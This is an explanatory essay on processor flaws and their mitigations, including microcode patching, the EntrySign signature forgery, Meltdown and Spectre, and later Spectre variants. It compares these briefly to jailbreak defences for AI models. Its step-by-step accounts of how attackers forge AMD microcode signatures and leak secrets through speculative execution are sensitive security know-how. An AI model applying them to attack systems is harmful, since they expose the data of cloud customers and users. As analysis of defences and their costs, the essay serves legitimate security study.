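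These chips have little room for corrections. The K8 and K10 have eight match registers. Goldmont, a low-power Intel design, stores its microcode in groups of three microinstructions. Its read-only memory holds up to 7,936 groups and its patch memory holds 128, less than 2 per cent as many (Wang, Nikolaev and Ravindran, 2025).

Intel introduced microcode updates with the Pentium Pro in 1995, and AMD with the K7 in 1999. Koppe and colleagues think the Pentium division flaw arguably encouraged manufacturers to develop them, since the cost of replacing the chips had shown how valuable it would be to fix them after sale. The K7's update mechanism was itself defective and appeared in the processor's errata list.

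### What an update cannot reach

A match register can divert the processor only at an address in the microcode. On the K8 and K10, hardware decodes common arithmetic and logical instructions for speed, so they never pass through the microcode memory and an update cannot intercept them. Gabriele Svelto, who analyses crash reports for the Firefox browser, says manufacturers can rarely use microcode to correct mistakes in circuits on a critical path, the chain of operations that limits how fast a chip can run.

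According to Svelto, some corrections work only if the start-up software loads them while the processor is initialising, because it may be too late to reconfigure the core once the operating system starts. For these corrections, owners depend on the computer's manufacturer to issue new start-up software, which many devices never receive.

An update also cannot undo physical damage, as owners of Raptor Lake processors found. In AMD's EPYC 9004, a voltage regulator inside the chip can start up wrongly and deliver too high a voltage, after which the processor may never boot again (erratum 1446). AMD offers a mitigation for machines that have not failed yet, and tells customers whose machines have failed to contact their AMD representative.

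Loading a microcode update carries some risk. An AMD EPYC 9004 processor may behave unpredictably if it receives new microcode while it is running any of 15 earlier versions and one of a core's two instruction streams is halted (erratum 1518). AMD's workaround is a change to the system software that loads the update.

### Switching a feature off

Many of the workarounds in AMD's guides change a configuration bit. These bits are in control registers that the start-up software or operating system can write to, and each changes how some part of the processor operates. Designers include them for testing and so that, if a new optimisation turns out to be faulty, the maker can turn it off and fall back on a slower method that works. How much this slows the processor depends on how much it relied on that part.

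A processor flaw hurt AMD badly in 2007. Its first processors with four cores on one chip, sold as Barcelona for servers and Phenom for desktops, sometimes mishandled address translations. Programs refer to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor converts to physical ones using tables in memory. It keeps recent conversions in a small store called the translation lookaside buffer, or TLB. When a program first uses or changes a block of memory, the processor records this in the block's table entry. If that entry was moving from one cache to another at that moment, an outdated copy could survive, and the machine could crash or corrupt data.

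The workaround stopped the processor from caching these table entries, so it had to fetch them from much slower main memory. AMD estimated the slowdown at around 10 per cent, though some programs slowed considerably more. Most desktop owners would never have met the error, so the slowdown was not worth it for them, and some preferred to leave the workaround off. Server operators could hardly take that risk with other people's data. AMD held back general shipments of Barcelona and released a corrected revision in spring 2008. The episode is still well known among people who test processors, and *GoldenFuzz* (2025), a paper on automated ways of finding hardware bugs, cites AMD's documentation of it.

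Intel had an easier time switching off TSX, a feature it introduced in 2013. TSX is meant to speed up programs in which several cores work on the same data. Normally a core locks the data while changing it, and the others wait. With TSX, a core goes ahead without a lock, and the processor cancels its changes if another core has interfered. In August 2014 Intel announced that the feature could cause unpredictable behaviour and issued microcode that disabled it on the affected chips. Intel offered TSX again in later processors, but further problems followed, including a way to leak secrets through it. In 2021 Intel disabled it by default on many of those processors.

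Most owners did not notice the loss of TSX, because programs check whether it is available before using it and fall back on locks if it is not. Programmers have to provide this slower version anyway, since an attempt to use TSX can fail for ordinary reasons. Buyers who had chosen the processor for TSX lost out, and Intel did not offer them a new chip.

Programs had no substitute for address translation, so every program had to take the slower path inside the processor all the time.

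### EntrySign: a flaw in the update route

Attackers could also use updates to change chips after sale, so manufacturers sign them. In 2025 Google researchers showed that attackers could forge signatures that passed AMD's check. *EntrySign* (2026), a security notice from the maker of Ubuntu Linux, lists AMD processors from the Zen 1 design through Zen 5 as affected.

A manufacturer normally signs a short fingerprint of a file rather than the whole file, so the signature is only as trustworthy as the fingerprint. The fingerprint should come from a hash function, a procedure for which nobody can find two files with the same result, even though everyone knows how it works. AMD instead used CMAC, which two parties with a shared secret key use to check each other's messages. Google identified this choice as the root of the problem in an explanation quoted in a mailing-list post on Openwall (2025).

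CMAC divides a file into blocks of 16 bytes, m₁, m₂ and so on, and works through them in order:

cᵢ = E(cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ mᵢ)

Here E is encryption with the key and ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit. The last block gets slightly different treatment, and the final c is the fingerprint. Nobody can predict the fingerprint without the key, but anyone who has the key can also run E in reverse. A forger can therefore write almost any file, leave block j blank, and calculate forwards from the beginning to get cⱼ₋₁ and backwards from a genuine file's fingerprint to get cⱼ. Setting the blank block to D(cⱼ) ⊕ cⱼ₋₁, where D is decryption, joins the two halves. The forged file then has the same fingerprint as the genuine one, so AMD's signature on the genuine file is also valid for the forged one.

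Every processor must contain the key to check a microcode update, so the key was hard to keep secret. The researchers recognised the key from an old Zen 1 chip as the worked example in a public American standard, and AMD had used it until at least Zen 4. In the discussion in Openwall's *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), one participant argued that AMD's engineers apparently had not realised the key needed to be secret, and that a well-tested example was a sensible choice on that assumption.

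To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers published an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, so an update like this could weaken it.

An attacker needs administrator rights to load microcode, and on a home computer anyone with those rights is already in control. The danger was greater in cloud data centres, where the company running the server has administrator rights. AMD's SEV-SNP technology encrypts a customer's virtual machine to prevent even that company from reading it. According to SecurityWeek's *AMD Patches CPU Vulnerability That Could Break Confidential Computing Protections*, the flaw received a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

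AMD responded with a microcode update, sent by the same route that the flaw had compromised. The update replaces the faulty check with one that uses a proper hash function. But according to Tenable's *CVE-2024-56161*, an entry in a vulnerability database, the mistake is in the loader in the processor's read-only memory, which AMD cannot alter. The old check returns after each restart, so the new one has to be in place before an attacker can load anything. Ubuntu therefore tells its users that an operating system update is not enough and that they need new start-up software from their computer's maker. AMD has mitigated EntrySign, but machines whose makers no longer issue such software may stay exposed for as long as people use them.

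### A specification, a trigger and a hook

Engineers need a specification to identify which behaviour is wrong before they can correct a chip this way. They also need to know enough about what triggers the error to intercept it or switch off the part responsible. Finally, the chip needs a hook, such as a match register or a configuration bit, that its designers built in before it was sold. AMD had all three for the sleep bug in its Rome processors, though it could use the hook only to keep the cores awake.

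A developer has many hooks for changing the behaviour of a hosted AI model, but can't reach any in a copy that someone has downloaded. No model has a specification as exact as a processor's. Triggers are harder to compare. Once someone reports a jailbreak, the developer knows one prompt that works, much as AMD knows the conditions that trigger an erratum. But a match register only has to recognise one fixed address, while a classifier has to determine whether a new prompt is another version of the same attack.

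## Meltdown and Spectre: closing a hardware leak from other layers

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws that let one program read another's secrets on most computers then in use. Both come from techniques that make processors fast. Nobody could rewire the chips already sold, so the makers of operating systems, compilers, microcode and browsers each changed their own layer to stop the leak. Whether Spectre is a good precedent for AI models, as Sinha and colleagues suggest, depends on how much those changes slowed computers and how many attacks they prevented. Researchers have measured the slowdown fairly well, but there is much less evidence about the attacks prevented.

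### Caches and guesses

A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid most of these waits, it keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A program can detect whether a value was in the cache by timing the read. The timing can reveal how another program has used the same memory. Security researchers call this kind of unintended trace a side channel.

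Processors also work ahead while they wait. Suppose a program must check that an item number is smaller than the length of a list before it reads the item, and the length is still on its way from main memory. The processor predicts the result of the check from earlier results, saves a copy of its registers (the few values it is working on), and carries on. This is called speculative execution. A correct prediction saves time. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores the saved registers and takes the other path. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) reports that an Intel chip in a tablet computer could run nearly 200 instructions ahead.

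After a wrong guess, the processor restores only the registers, so anything that the cancelled instructions brought into the cache stays there. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the program never receives their results.

An attacker can use the traces that cancelled instructions leave in the cache to read secret data one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker prepares a table of 256 entries, spaced so that each occupies a different block of the cache, and clears them all from the cache. Instructions that the processor will later cancel then read the secret byte and load the table entry with that number into the cache. After the processor cancels them, the attacker times a read of every entry. If entry 83 arrives quickly and the other 255 arrive slowly, the secret byte was 83, the code for a capital S.

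Meltdown and Spectre differ in how the attacker gets those instructions to run.

### Meltdown: a forbidden value used too early

The kernel of an operating system can read all of a computer's memory, while an ordinary program may read only its own. In 2018 most systems listed the kernel's memory in every program's page table, which translates memory addresses, and marked those entries as off limits to the program. According to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), this saved time whenever control passed between a program and the kernel. The kernel's memory typically included a mapping of all physical memory, so anyone who could read the kernel's memory could read all of physical memory.

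If a program tries to read a kernel address, the processor raises an exception, which normally stops the program. But processors do not run instructions strictly in order. They start each one as soon as its inputs are ready, and this gave Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues the opening they describe in *Meltdown* (2018):

1. The attacker's program reads a byte of kernel memory, which it has no right to do.
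2. Before the processor raises the exception, the instructions that follow use the byte to fetch one entry of the attacker's table.
3. The processor raises the exception and cancels those instructions. The program catches the exception, times its table and finds the entry that is still in the cache.

Meltdown worked on Intel designs going back to at least 2010, whatever the operating system. CERT Coordination Center's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018) rates the difficulty of a successful Meltdown attack as low, because nearly the same code works everywhere.

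### Spectre: a program led into a wrong guess

In a Spectre attack, the attacker gets the victim program to read its own secrets at a moment when correctly following its instructions would not involve reading them. The victim is allowed to access that memory, so no program reads memory that is closed to it.

Variant 1 exploits checks such as whether an item number falls within a list. The victim might be a kernel routine that accepts an item number from any program, checks it and looks up the item. The attacker first sends many valid numbers, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then makes sure that the list's length is not in the cache and sends a number far beyond the end of the list, chosen to point to a secret. While the processor waits for the length, it predicts that the check will pass, reads the secret and runs the next step of the routine.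 If that step uses the secret to look up something else, it leaves a trace in the cache. Researchers call existing code that leaks in this way a gadget.

A demonstration program by Kocher and colleagues used this method to read about 10 kilobytes a second. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, the language of web pages, that read private memory from the Chrome process it ran in. A malicious page might therefore have been able to read data from another site that shared the process.

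Variant 2 exploits the processor's guesses about where a jump will go, so it does not need a check. Some jumps in a program take their destination from memory, and while the processor waits for it, it guesses from a record of recent jumps. On the chips that Kocher and colleagues tested, the record did not separate one program's jumps from another's, and it matched jumps by only part of their addresses. An attacker's program running on the same core could therefore fill the record with a destination of its choice, and the processor would briefly send the victim program there too. The victim's code contained no mistake, but Kocher and colleagues sent it to two consecutive instructions, in a library that Windows programs share, that happened to work as a gadget.

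Both Spectre variants worked on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips. They take more effort to exploit than Meltdown because the attacker has to study the program being attacked, and CERT/CC rates their difficulty as high.

### The first mitigations, layer by layer

The mitigation for Meltdown went into the operating system. Kernel page-table isolation gives each program a page table that leaves out almost all of the kernel, so a forbidden read has almost nothing to fetch. The computer switches to a fuller table when the kernel takes over and switches back when the kernel finishes. Researchers had developed the technique, under the name KAISER, before they knew of Meltdown. They designed it for the much smaller problem of programs finding out where the kernel was in memory.

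In the doctoral thesis *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, Behrens (2022) measured each switch at 206 clock cycles on an Intel chip from 2014, compared with 49 cycles for the instruction that enters the kernel.

Page-table isolation does not stop Spectre, because the victim program reads only memory it is allowed to read. For variant 1, programmers and compilers have to change the vulnerable code. After a check, they can add an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result. Kocher and colleagues warned that doing this after every check would slow programs severely, and that doing it only in security-critical routines would not be enough, since an attacker can use any gadget in the same process. Linux developers marked the risky places in the kernel by hand. For JavaScript, Firefox uses a method that slows programs less. Before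 each lookup in a list, an extra instruction sets the item number to zero if it is out of range, so even if the processor guesses wrong, it fetches only the first item.

Variant 2 was mitigated in two layers. Microcode could not correct the processor's record of jumps, but it could add controls over that record. One control tells the processor to clear the record, which Linux does when it switches between programs. Another, called Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation, stops ordinary programs from influencing guesses inside the kernel. On older chips the operating system had to set this control again at every entry to the kernel, and Behrens found that it turned off this kind of guessing for ordinary programs too. Linux developers considered the control too slow.

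They preferred retpolines, a compiler technique from Google. When a program calls a subroutine, the processor records where the call came from and predicts that the program will return there. A retpoline replaces a vulnerable jump with a call and a return, and overwrites the return address with the jump's real destination. The processor still predicts a return to the place of the call, where the compiler has put a harmless loop, and it runs that loop until it has the real destination. It therefore doesn't use the attacker's entries in its record of jumps. Retpolines protect only recompiled code, and on the 2014 chip each one added 28 cycles to a jump that had taken 16.

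Browsers needed their own mitigations because they run code from any website the user visits. Timing the cache requires a precise clock, and Chrome had already made its built-in clock less precise to hinder such attacks. Kocher and colleagues instead started a second thread that continuously counted down in shared memory, and used the count as a clock. In January 2018, browser makers made their timers coarser and disabled the shared memory that such a clock requires. This slows attackers down, but they can average out the imprecision by repeating their measurements. Later that year, Google turned on site isolation in desktop Chrome, which puts each website in a separate process. A page can still read the memory of its own process, but that memory should contain little from other sites.

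Kocher and colleagues called all software and microcode countermeasures "stop-gap measures". *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, similarly describes mitigations for faulty hardware as "best-effort measures" that reduce the opportunities for attack or make attacks harder, but do not guarantee safety.

### What new chips could remove

Chip designers could remove Meltdown because the processor was breaking a clear rule, and the fix was to stop it passing forbidden values on to later instructions. AMD's processors had never passed such values on. The Intel chips from 2019 onwards in Behrens's tests do not need page-table isolation, but older Intel chips still do.

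Spectre is harder to fix because there is no forbidden read to block. At the time of the guess, the result of the check is not yet available, so the processor cannot distinguish a harmless lookup from a harmful one. Waiting for every check would close the leak, but it would also remove most of the speed gained by guessing.

Kocher and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for designers to keep the guessing and hide its traces, for example by holding speculative reads outside the cache until the guess turns out to be right. A cancelled instruction can also delay a later one by occupying the multiplier or the connection to memory, and an attacker may be able to time that delay. They conclude that virtually any observable effect of speculation could leak a secret, and that processor makers and programmers would need to agree on what a chip may reveal. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019),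 Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google write that these side channels are "not mere bugs" but part of how optimisation works.

Mitigating Variant 2 now slows computers less than it used to. Newer Intel chips appear to keep the kernel's branch predictions separate from those of ordinary programs, so the operating system can turn on protection once, when the computer starts. Variant 1 remained in every processor that Behrens examined, including models designed well after 2018.

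Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, is more pessimistic. She agrees that Meltdown-type flaws proved manageable, but says the commonly used mitigations for the rest, even combined, protect against only a small subset of the variants. She expects future chips to become slower with each layer of mitigations and still be vulnerable.

### What the mitigations cost

The speed lost to mitigations, which many estimates in early 2018 put at alarming levels, depends on what a computer is doing. Most mitigations add work when control crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel. A program that calculates for an hour without calling the kernel loses little speed, while one that constantly reads files or sends messages loses time at every crossing.

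Behrens tested this on five Intel and three AMD processors designed between 2014 and 2021. He ran each benchmark with Linux's default mitigations, then turned them off one by one to see how much each contributed to the slowdown. He compared each machine only with itself, since newer chips are also faster for other reasons. This work also appeared in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek, 2022).

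Retbleed, published in 2022, attacks the return predictions that retpolines rely on. The ETH Zurich researchers who found it also measured how much the patches slow processors. Downfall, from 2023, leaks data through an Intel instruction that gathers values from scattered places in memory, and the slowdown figure for its patch is Intel's own estimate. In 2025 the Zurich group found Branch Privilege Injection, which gets around the separation of branch predictions between privilege levels in newer Intel chips, and measured the slowdown from Intel's microcode update.

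| Mitigations | Work the computer was doing | Processors | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux defaults, 2021–22 | Constant calls to the kernel | Older Intel | Over 30% |
| Linux defaults, 2021–22 | Constant calls to the kernel | Newest Intel tested | Under 3% |
| Linux and Firefox defaults, 2021–22 | JavaScript in a browser | All eight, 2014–2021 | About 15–25% |
| Linux defaults, 2021–22 | Long calculations in one program | All eight, 2014–2021 | Usually within 0.5%, never over 2% |
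| Host defaults, 2021–22 | Kernel calls inside a virtual machine | All eight, 2014–2021 | Within 3% |
| Retbleed patches, 2022 | The researchers' benchmarks | Affected AMD | 14% |
| Retbleed patches, 2022 | The researchers' benchmarks | Affected Intel | 39% |
| Downfall microcode, 2023 | Programs that rely heavily on gathering | Affected Intel | Up to 50% |
| Branch Privilege Injection microcode, 2025 | The researchers' benchmarks | Intel Alder Lake (2021) | Up to 2.7% |

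The top two rows show how much overhead a hardware fix removes. On the older chips, page-table isolation alone slowed the kernel benchmark by about 10 per cent. Another large part of the overhead came from defending against a family of attacks found after Meltdown, which required clearing internal buffers at every return from the kernel and took about 500 cycles each time. New chips need neither measure, and their overhead is about a tenth of that on the older chips.

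There was no such improvement for browsers. Firefox's protection for list lookups slows the browser by about 4 per cent, and a similar check on the types of objects slows it by about 6 per cent. Both mitigate variant 1, which still affects new chips. Much of the remaining slowdown came from a mitigation for Speculative Store Bypass, a relative of Spectre discovered a few months later. Linux turned this mitigation on for Firefox at the time but stopped doing so by default in January 2022, so the slowdown for browsers on later versions of Linux should be smaller than the table suggests.

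That change meant accepting some risk. When Behrens turned on the same mitigation for compute-heavy programs, which normally run without it, one slowed by as much as 34 per cent. The Linux developers had already judged the attack too difficult to justify such a slowdown for everyone.

At the start of 2022 Behrens was optimistic. Mitigations for the three earliest attacks still slowed new processors, but he wrote that everything discovered since had either been corrected quickly in hardware or could be mitigated with little slowdown. Retbleed appeared six months later, and its patches slowed some chips as much as any mitigation he had tested. The low figure for 2025 suggests that the slowdown does not simply grow with each discovery, as Randal feared it would, but a single microcode update is weak evidence of a trend.

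Cloud companies have a harder problem, because they run programs on the same chip for customers who do not trust one another. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 talk to developers at the Linux Plumbers Conference, argued that complete protection would mean emptying several buffers very often and halting neighbouring cores, a slowdown its speakers called unacceptable in realistic use. They proposed keeping more data out of the kernel's reach unless it was needed. Behrens built an experimental operating system on a similar idea, and it removed up to half of the overhead on older processors. Much of the overhead therefore comes from operating systems designed on the assumption that memory marked off limits was safe.

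### Why nobody recalled the processors

CERT/CC's first advice, published on 4 January 2018, was to replace the processor: "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware" (quoted in VentureBeat, 2018). Software patches would only mitigate the flaw.

This described the flaw accurately but was nearly useless as advice, because a customer who threw out a processor that week had no suitable replacement to buy. Every fast processor on the market used speculation and was therefore vulnerable to Spectre. CERT/CC listed 46 companies and projects, 36 of them as affected and only three as unaffected. One of the three was Raspberry Pi, whose small, cheap computers then used simple processors that do not speculate.

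CERT/CC later changed the note. The current version lists updates under "Solution" and says that replacing processors in existing systems "is not practical". It recommends only that organisations buying new computers consider how long the flaw is likely to last and how much the patches will slow their work. CERT/CC could recommend a new device for checkm8 in 2019 because Apple was selling newer iPhones without that flaw, but that option did not exist for Spectre in 2018.

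Intel had sold perhaps two million flawed Pentiums, while Kocher and colleagues estimated that billions of devices had processors vulnerable to Spectre. Those processors came from several competing companies, so customers could not punish Intel over Spectre by switching to AMD. Unlike Pentium owners, users got, within days or weeks, a mitigation that let them keep their computers, usually with a slowdown they would not notice.

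### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of criminals or spies stealing data with Meltdown or Spectre. CERT/CC's note, last revised in January 2022, still classifies the exploits as proof of concept. In 2021 the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site that scans uploaded files for malware, but they seem to have come from a commercial toolkit for testing defences.

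The mitigations probably helped, above all against Meltdown, which a single reusable program could have exploited to read the memory of almost any Intel machine. But the lack of known attacks has other possible explanations. An attacker must run code on the victim's computer before using either flaw, and someone who can do that can often steal data by simpler means. The attacks are also hard to detect, because a stolen password looks the same however the thief obtained it, and the processor cancels the instructions that read it.

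The record shows that computers with an unfixable flaw stayed in service for years without a known disaster, which is a weaker claim than the one Sinha and colleagues need. Nobody has been able to measure how much of this is due to the added layers and how much to attackers having better options. The second explanation may not apply to AI models, since typing a jailbreak into a chatbot is about as easy as an attack can be.

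### Choosing which attackers to defend against

The mitigations slow machines by a known amount, and the flaws have no known victims, so many owners would rather have the speed back. Linux has long let administrators turn off all the mitigations at once, or each one separately. Turning off everything is reckless on a shared machine, and choosing separately requires understanding every flaw. By 2025 the list of flaws had grown to 18 entries, with names such as SRBDS and TAA.

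That July, David Kaplan of AMD contributed documentation for a simpler method called attack vector controls, which became part of Linux 6.17. Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* asks administrators what kinds of attack are possible on their machine, and the kernel then selects the mitigations. In security terms, they choose a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what access the attacker has. There are five vectors:

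| Attack vector | Who might be spying on whom | When an administrator might turn the protection off |
|---|---|---|
| User to kernel | A program on the kernel | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| User to user | A program on another program | No untrusted programs run on the machine |
| Guest to host | A virtual machine on the system that runs it | No untrusted virtual machines |
| Guest to guest | A virtual machine on another one | No untrusted virtual machines, or only one |
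| Cross-thread | Code on one half of a core on code on the other half | Untrusted programs never share a core |

A laboratory that runs only its own simulations can turn off most of these protections and recover the lost speed. A cloud company that rents out virtual machines needs to protect those machines from one another and the host from attack. When researchers discover another flaw, Linux developers assign it to the relevant attack vectors, so administrators do not have to decide again which protections they need.

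The vectors overlap because a program that can read the kernel can read everything else, so protecting users from one another also requires protecting the kernel. Kaplan (2025) explains in *Document new attack vector controls* that the controls are still separate because kernel developers decide what code runs inside the kernel and may be able to reduce that risk later, but they don't control the code in other people's programs.

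The only way to stop some attacks between a core's two instruction streams is to disable one stream. Linux leaves both on by default because disabling one would slow the machine too much, so these attacks remain possible unless an administrator disables one.

Home users may wonder whether web pages count as untrusted programs. The Linux documentation says that the flaws Linux mitigates have generally not been shown to be exploitable from inside a browser's sandbox, the restricted environment in which web pages run. The JavaScript attack by Kocher and colleagues is consistent with this because it read the browser's memory rather than the kernel's, and the browser is responsible for protecting against it.

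Also in 2025, Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, decided to drop some Spectre mitigations for graphics processors. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that the change was planned for Ubuntu 25.10 and would make some work up to 20 per cent faster. The change affects only software that uses the graphics chip for general calculation, not games. Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025) quotes the companies' reasoning that the kernel already mitigates Spectre, so a second set of protections in the graphics software added too little security to justify the lost performance. Anyone who runs a modified kernel without the Spectre patches gets a warning.

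The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision, which Intel had already made for its own packages. Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* notes that Intel distributed its own ready-made versions of this software with the mitigations off. Ubuntu's users had therefore been losing performance to a protection that the manufacturer did not use in its own packages.

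## Spectre from 2018 to 2026: new variants after each mitigation

Since January 2018, researchers have kept finding new Spectre attacks, many of which work on computers with every default mitigation turned on. Most of the later attacks are forms of variant 2, in which an attacker makes the processor guess the wrong destination for a jump in someone else's program. Each mitigation relied on an assumption about how processors make these guesses, and researchers repeatedly found processors for which it was false. Chip makers and Linux developers fixed most of these cases, but the underlying weakness remains in 2026.

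### Sorting the attacks

Within a year of the disclosure there were so many variants, with such confusing names, that few people could keep track of them. Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, sorted the Spectre attacks by the part of the processor that makes the wrong guess:

- **Pattern history table.** It predicts whether a program will take a conditional branch. Variant 1 exploits it.
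- **Branch target buffer.** It predicts where a jump will go. Variant 2 exploits it.
- **Return stack buffer.** It predicts where a subroutine will return, and retpolines rely on it.
- **Store-to-load prediction.** The processor guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier write that is still unfinished. Speculative Store Bypass, also known as variant 4, exploits this.

Canella and colleagues also sorted the ways of training a branch predictor. An attacker can train it from inside the victim's program or from another program, using either the victim's own branch or a different one whose address the predictor treats as the same. Nobody had tried all four combinations on every part. They tested the missing cases and found four new ways to train the predictor and two new Meltdown-type attacks.

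Most of the defences that Canella and colleagues examined, including some already in use, did not stop every variant. Many blocked only one route by which a secret could leak. InvisiSpec, a proposed chip design, hid only the traces left in the cache, so it left open the other routes that Kocher and colleagues had warned about. Canella and colleagues could still leak data through the translation lookaside buffer on Intel and ARM chips, even with an instruction that makes the processor wait after a check.

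Linux developers protected the kernel against variant 1 by fixing risky places one at a time. In April 2018, when they had protected about 15 places, an automated tool flagged 736 possible weak spots, many of them false alarms. A year later the developers had protected around 120 places. They had also removed the protection from 13, which suggests they were unsure where it was needed.

### Assumptions that failed, 2022 to 2025

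Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT found one of the most important recent attacks. Their paper, *TONTOU*, also traces most of the earlier history of variant 2. The table groups the attacks by the mitigation they defeated.

| Attack | Mitigation it defeated | Assumption behind the mitigation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retbleed (2022) | Retpolines | Attackers cannot steer the prediction of a return | Intel chips: refill the return stack when it runs out. AMD chips: send all kernel returns through one protected return |
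| Inception (2023) | AMD's single protected return | Only real calls add entries to the return stack | Safe RET, which adds a harmless entry just before each return |
| Branch History Injection (2022, 2024) | Intel's hardware isolation | A program that cannot insert kernel predictions cannot influence them | Clear or isolate the branch history on entry to the kernel |
| Post-Barrier Spectre (2024) | The predictor barrier | The barrier clears every prediction | New microcode for Intel chips |
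| Branch Privilege Injection (May 2025) | Intel's hardware isolation | The processor knows which predictions belong to the kernel | New microcode |
| Training Solo (May 2025) | Hardware isolation and history clearing | Attackers must train the predictor from their own program | Clear the history again after risky kernel code; a new instruction that blocks old history |
| VMScape (September 2025) | Isolation of virtual machines from their host | The separation covers every program on the host | Clear the predictor before returning to the program that manages the virtual machine |

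On some Intel chips, retpolines fail when the return stack is empty, because the chip then predicts the return's target from the branch target buffer, which an attacker can fill. Intel knew about this early on and advised refilling the stack at every entry to the kernel. Retbleed still worked because a long chain of returns inside the kernel could use up the new entries.

Inception exploited the fact that AMD processors check the branch target buffer before they have decoded an instruction. They can therefore act on a predicted call where the program contains no call. Each of these phantom calls puts an address the attacker has chosen on the return stack.

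Even with Intel's hardware isolation, a program could influence which of the kernel's predictions the processor used. It did this by shaping the branch history, a record of the processor's recent path through the code, before calling the kernel. In 2022 the attack seemed to need eBPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel, so denying eBPF to ordinary users looked like a sufficient defence. In 2024 researchers found code already in the kernel that attackers could use instead.

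Post-Barrier Spectre came from a simpler mistake in the predictor barrier, the command that clears old predictions. Wikner (2024), in *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation*, reports that two Intel core designs kept some return predictions because of faulty microcode. Intel could correct this because the barrier had a clear specification that the chips did not meet.

Branch Privilege Injection exploited a delay in Intel's chips, which update the branch predictor slightly after a branch has run. If the computer enters the kernel before the update, the chip can record an ordinary program's prediction as the kernel's. AMD's *Privilege Desynchronization* (2025) reports that AMD's processors are not affected.

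Training Solo was a more serious challenge to isolation, because it would work even if the isolation were perfect. The attacker gets the kernel to train its own predictor, for instance through small filters that any program may ask the kernel to run. VMScape, found at ETH Zurich, exploited a boundary that the mitigations had left exposed, the one between a customer's virtual machine and the ordinary program that manages it on the host. An attacker in the virtual machine could steer the processor's guesses in that program and read its memory at about 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 chip.

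### TONTOU: an attack between cleaning and use

Many mitigations for variant 2 clean or isolate the predictor before the kernel uses it. There is always a gap between the two steps, and designers assumed that an attacker could do nothing during it. Trujillo and Yan showed in August 2026 that an attacker can contaminate the predictor again in this gap. They named this class of attacks TONTOU, for "time-of-neutralization to time-of-use", after a familiar type of software bug in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

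They reached the gap with interrupts, which constantly make a computer pause its work to handle events such as key presses, network packets and timers, then resume. Linux lets any program set a timer to the nanosecond, so an attacker can set one, call the kernel, and try to make the timer go off inside the gap. The kernel then runs an interrupt handler, whose jumps and calls change the predictor in ways designers had regarded as harmless noise.

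Safe RET, AMD's defence against Inception, leaves a very small gap. It works in four steps:

1. Instead of returning directly, the kernel jumps to the Safe RET routine.
2. The routine makes a call, which puts a harmless address on top of the processor's return stack.
3. It removes the matching entry from the software's own stack, so that the program will still return to the right place.
4. It executes the return. The processor briefly guesses the harmless address, then corrects itself.

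The attack has to interrupt the routine between step 2 and the return in step 4. This gap is two instructions (six bytes) long and usually lasts tens of nanoseconds, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Trujillo and Yan lengthened it by running a second program on the other half of the same core, which kept pushing those six bytes out of the cache so the processor had to fetch them again. By calling the kernel's `write` function repeatedly, they got 5 to 12 per cent of interrupts to land in the gap. In about 2 per cent of cases they also controlled the two registers they needed.

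The interrupt alone would have been of little use to them because any addresses it left on the return stack would come from the kernel's own code. They therefore combined it with Inception, using phantom calls during the handler to fill the stack with an address they had chosen. When the handler finished, the return in step 4 briefly went to code that leaks a secret.

They added test code to the kernel on four processor generations and counted how often the attack caused the misprediction they wanted. Each figure is an average over ten million attempts.

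| Processor | Protection under attack | Successful wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Zen 2 | Safe RET | 0.75% |
| AMD Zen 4 | Safe RET | None |
| Intel Cascade Lake Refresh | Branch history cleared by software | 0.037% |
| Intel Arrow Lake | Branch history isolated by hardware | 0.22% |

Zen 4 resisted because Inception corrupts only part of its return stack, not the top entry. The method on the Intel chips relied instead on the interrupt handler, which leaves a similar branch history each time it runs. A jump the attacker has trained and a jump in the victim's code can therefore look alike to the predictor. A fifth processor, Intel's Raptor Lake, showed no wrong guesses, even though its protection has the same name as Arrow Lake's. Intel seems to have implemented one advertised defence in two different ways.

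Trujillo and Yan carried out a complete attack only on the Zen 2 machine, which ran Linux 6.14 with its default mitigations. The attack first has to find the kernel in memory, because Linux changes its location at each boot. This step succeeded in all ten attempts and took about nine minutes. The attack then read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with 92 per cent accuracy. In a separate trial, they searched memory for `/etc/shadow`, the file that holds scrambled versions of users' passwords. They found it in five of ten attempts, after 18 minutes on average, and could then copy its contents.

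This is good evidence against Safe RET, because the attack required only the ability to run an ordinary program on the machine. It is weaker evidence about the other three chips, where the researchers stole no data and at most made the chips guess wrong.

### How AMD, Intel and Arm responded

On 5 February 2026, Trujillo and Yan told AMD and Intel about the attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), two AMD engineers, Borislav Petkov and David Kaplan, wrote a Linux patch dated 2 June. If an interrupt arrives during Safe RET, the kernel now sets the registers as if the routine had finished and continues without executing the vulnerable return.

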